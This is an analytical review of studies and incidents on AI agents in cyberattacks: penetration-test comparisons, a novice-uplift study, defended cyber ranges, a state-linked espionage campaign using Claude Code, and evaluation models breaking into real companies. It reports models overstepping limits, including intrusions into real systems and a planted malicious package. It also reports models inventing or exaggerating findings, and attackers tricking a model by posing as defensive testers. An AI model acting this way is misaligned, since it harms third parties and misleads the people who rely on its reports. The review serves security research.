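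False alarms were a weakness of ARTEMIS. Of the 71 reports the professionals made, only two were wrong. The second-placed version of ARTEMIS was wrong in two of 11, and the GPT-5 version in five of 11, even though the harness checked findings before reporting them. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had sent it back to the login page with a code that normally means success. A person looking at the screen would have seen at once that the login had failed.

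ARTEMIS also had trouble with anything that needed a mouse. Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave them control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS found the page too, but reported only some minor faults in its settings and moved on. Working from a command line did help once, when both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose pages modern browsers would not load, and which none of the professionals got into.

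The researchers then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four weaknesses it had missed, giving it hints at five levels of detail and up to two hours per attempt. It found each weakness at least once, but in only eight of the 20 attempts. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had the technical skill but often failed to recognise what it was looking at. That fits most of the results, though one attempt per weakness at each hint level is limited evidence. According to the results table, the agent found the Windows weakness when told only which machine to examine, but missed it when given the most detailed hint.

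### Permission to attack

The study measured how well the agents find and report weaknesses, which is what a client pays a penetration tester for. Ten separate weaknesses on ten machines would make an excellent report, but an intruder may not be able to use them to get any further into the network. A single weak password can be enough for an intruder if it gives access to the right system.

ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness as soon as it found one, while the best professionals were more likely to use it to get further into the network. No participant had a final goal such as taking over the network, so the study doesn't show whether ARTEMIS could have reached one.

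Nobody had to avoid detection, either, because the university's IT staff knew about the test. When the security systems flagged an action that the staff would normally have blocked, they let it through. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but they don't report how many actions the staff approved or who had taken them. Those details would have been very useful, because if the staff let through five of ARTEMIS's flagged actions in the first hour, a real intruder using it would probably have been stopped early.

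The professionals' results also suggest that a real network can have many openings that nobody planted. In about ten hours, each of them found at least one critical weakness that gave control of a machine, even though the university ran monthly scans and had a policy on fixing weaknesses.

### RAND's novices

AI agents are a worry both because they might perform as well as professionals and because they might help people with no training. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested the second concern in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study at RAND, a US research organisation, with funding from AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, both novices and technically skilled users, attempted a series of hacking challenges. Half could use AI models as chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked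 without AI.

The researchers found little measurable difference between participants with and without chatbots. On the easiest of three complete attacks, completion rates with AI were 18 percentage points higher for novices and five points higher for technical participants, but the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. Almost no one finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, but this difference was not significant either, and the comparison excludes everyone who gave up.

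AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it taught them some basics and encouraged them to continue. It also hindered them, since half of the people with access to AI had a model refuse a request.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models from early 2026. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The human participants had been given up to eight hours.

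The models in the second experiment were newer and could run their own commands, and RAND's results can't show how much each change contributed. The second experiment had no novices, but RAND infers that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That seems reasonable for challenges like these, where the agent needs so little from its user. A real attack would also require the novice to choose a target and recognise when the agent falsely claims success.

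RAND also concludes that tests on undefended targets are becoming too easy and don't measure how AI helps defenders. It therefore wants tests in which someone detects the attack and fights back, though it acknowledges that these cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

### What a defender changes

Noisy, exhaustive attacks carry no penalty on an undefended range. With a defender watching, each scan or guessed password may give the agent away.

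If every command has a 1% chance of provoking a response that ends the attack, an agent that needs 20 commands will avoid that response 82% of the time (0.99^20). An agent that needs 108, the number Claude Sonnet 4 issued in one of its failed runs, will avoid it about 34% of the time. Two agents with identical scores on a range without active defenders could therefore perform very differently on a range that has them. The unproductive commands that many agents issued in the early experiments would also reduce their chances of success much more.

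Some commands are much noisier than others, so the real calculation is more complicated. But the long runs and repeated attempts behind much of the success on ranges also give a defender more time to notice the attack.

A defender can also take back access the agent has gained, so that passwords stop working and captured machines drop off the network. A failed login usually means the agent made a mistake on a range without a defender, but on a defended range the same password may have worked an hour earlier. The agent has to notice that its notes are out of date, and agents have often done badly at checking their assumptions.

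Automated protection is a weaker test than an active defender. An attacker can keep trying things against software with fixed rules until something works, but a person or an AI agent can respond to those attempts. Liu and colleagues found that agents could already alter their attack messages to get past protective software on the machines in their test range.

### Adding defenders to a range

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has some of the clearest numbers on how active defenders affect an attack. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 spend an hour attacking each of two MHBench networks, a small copy of the Equifax network and an office network of 30 machines. They repeated the attacks with AI agents defending the network in different ways and counted the flags the attacker captured.

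| Defence | Small Equifax copy | Office network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine hardly helped. In the copy of the Equifax network, the attacker used an identical web server that had no defender. In the office network, one defender cut off all access to its machine, including its own, and the attacker got in through the other nine web servers.

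Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely, and one agent could do it for less than $3 in model fees. But in the office network, the defenders did this by blocking incoming connections so thoroughly that no one, including customers, could have reached any of the servers. The scoring counted only flags, so this was a perfect defence even though it would have shut down the company.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also covers two harder networks, built by a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. In a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker took all 16 machines without a defender and none with a defender. In a business network, a defender running on Opus 4.6 cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace.

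A smaller model defending the same business network detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had, but it never changed the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. Despite the faster detection, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

The defenders had large advantages in these experiments. They knew the whole layout of the network, held the administrators' passwords and could read the monitoring systems. In the two harder networks, they also had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack began. Real security teams know their own networks better than intruders do, but seldom this well, and they can't count on half an hour's warning.

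An earlier experiment did penalize downtime. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests between two teams of agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had 15 minutes to attack the other's machine while protecting an identical one of its own, and lost points whenever its services stopped working.

The defending agents fixed at least one weakness in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time. The defenders had the higher success rate only when any fix counted as success. They fixed something and kept every service running in 23.9% of cases, so more than half of the successful repairs came with some interruption to service. They did both without an intrusion in only 15.2% of cases.

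Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and defence under these stricter standards, but with 46 teams, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The 15.2% figure is a harsh measure of defence, because nobody broke into about 72% of the machines. Many stayed unbreached without any repair because the attacking agent couldn't get in within 15 minutes.

No agent faced a human security team in these defended ranges, and the attacking models were older than the ones that beat Zero Energy. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra evaded detection only about half the time, which suggests that a good security team would have a chance against the newer models. The tests provide little evidence about whether the team would act in time.

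### An espionage campaign with people in charge

Real attackers have been using agents for more than a year. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to break into organisations abroad. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed successful intrusions at only "a handful" of them.

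The attackers built a harness that split each intrusion into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and that the jobs were defensive testing. According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, from mapping the networks to sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

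People chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen login details on further machines, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent between one and four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving it.

The 80% to 90% figure measures share of effort, not how much that effort contributed to the attacks' success. A few minutes of an experienced person's judgement can prevent hours of wasted work, and in AutoPenBench a human adviser tripled the agent's success rate. Because a person intervened at each major stage, these intrusions weren't end-to-end successes by the standard of the range experiments.

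The reviews also caught mistakes. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False claims probably mattered more here than on a range, where a flag or a check on the server shows whether an attack worked.

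A handful of successes out of 30 is a low rate compared with what agents with a good toolkit scored on cyber ranges in the same period, but these targets were large organisations chosen for their value. For a spy, a few such intrusions would justify the whole campaign. The attackers mostly used free, widely available hacking tools and put their own work into connecting those tools to the model.

Anthropic caught the campaign by monitoring how people used its model. This kind of detection works only if the attacker uses a model hosted by a company that monitors its use, so it can't catch an attacker who runs a downloaded model.

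### Companies that didn't notice

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had entered real companies' systems. Nobody had intended these companies as targets or prepared them for the tests, and the models weren't following a person's plan. The incidents are therefore unusually direct evidence about real networks.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by AI models at three organisations. The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. They found no complex flaws and apparently didn't need any. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

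Another model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into. A third, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The library's automated security removed the package after about an hour. By then the model had login details from one of those systems, which belonged to a security company, and it used them to get into that company's database.

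Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In its September assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic reported that the models had not tried to hide their actions. The seven runs involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, though the models spent only part of that time inside the companies' systems.

These incidents can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Anthropic searched its records for cases in which a model had broken in and doesn't report how many attempts on real systems failed. The model that scanned 9,000 targets didn't seriously attack most of them, so its success rate isn't one in 9,000. The cases do show that agents could break into some real companies with simple methods and without a human adviser, and that at least two of those companies had no working alarm.

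Other developers' models mostly got in the same way. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Meta among the developers affected and reports that most of the models used basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

When Martin wrote in September, security officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the progress of the models. But the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, reports a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers ran harnesses intended for penetration testing with cheap downloadable models or with model access bought from unofficial resellers.

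*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from a failure immediately and cost little to run on many targets at once. They don't add new techniques. The NCSC says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

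Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold from which an agent or a person could continue. These results were more modest than a takeover of Zero Energy, but large organisations were also affected. One of these harnesses was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

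This is consistent with AISI's finding that the newest models do original research. The criminals were using cheaper, older models, and they had no reason to do original research while exposed passwords and unfixed flaws still got them into victims' networks. The lack of new techniques in these attacks is therefore weak evidence about the limits of the best models.

The NCSC also says that the agents are noisy, so defenders can detect them easily. It warns that this could change if someone builds a harness designed for stealth. The range experiments gave developers little reason to build one, since hardly any of them awarded points for avoiding detection.

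### Guarded networks and neglected ones

One view is that ranges make agents look more capable than they are, because a real network has people watching it. Tests on defended ranges support this view, and so does the university test, where the security systems would have blocked some actions if the staff hadn't stepped in. The opposite view is that ranges are too hard. Builders of a range like Zero Energy spend months securing it, while many companies have old machines, reused passwords and nobody looking at the alerts.

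British officials lean towards the second view. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says attackers can now find and use, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, blames "tech on the cheap". The think tank IAPS, in its analysis of the espionage campaign, *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, expects hospitals and schools to have particular trouble keeping up, because attackers often target them and they have little money for defence.

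Both views can be right, since they describe different networks. Which one matters more depends on the attacker. A spy who needs data from one particular bank has to get past that bank's security team, so a success rate from an undefended range probably overstates the chance of getting in. A criminal who will rob anyone only needs to find one neglected network. Even with a 1% chance at each company, 300 independent attempts would give the agent about a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

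Detection works less well against this second kind of attacker. A company that spots and blocks the agent protects itself, but the agent moves on to another company, which may not be watching. So far, the evidence from outside the laboratory is mostly about such companies. It suggests that even agents well short of the best can break into poorly maintained networks, but it doesn't show how the best agents would do against a network that is well maintained and closely monitored.

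Defenders could use the same agents to find their weak points before attackers do, as the university did with ARTEMIS. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official whose argument Martin reported in September, thinks attackers will benefit more in the short term because they can use AI more freely. The defended ranges illustrate his point, since a defending agent that crashes a server harms the network it is meant to protect, while an attacking agent that does so loses some time.
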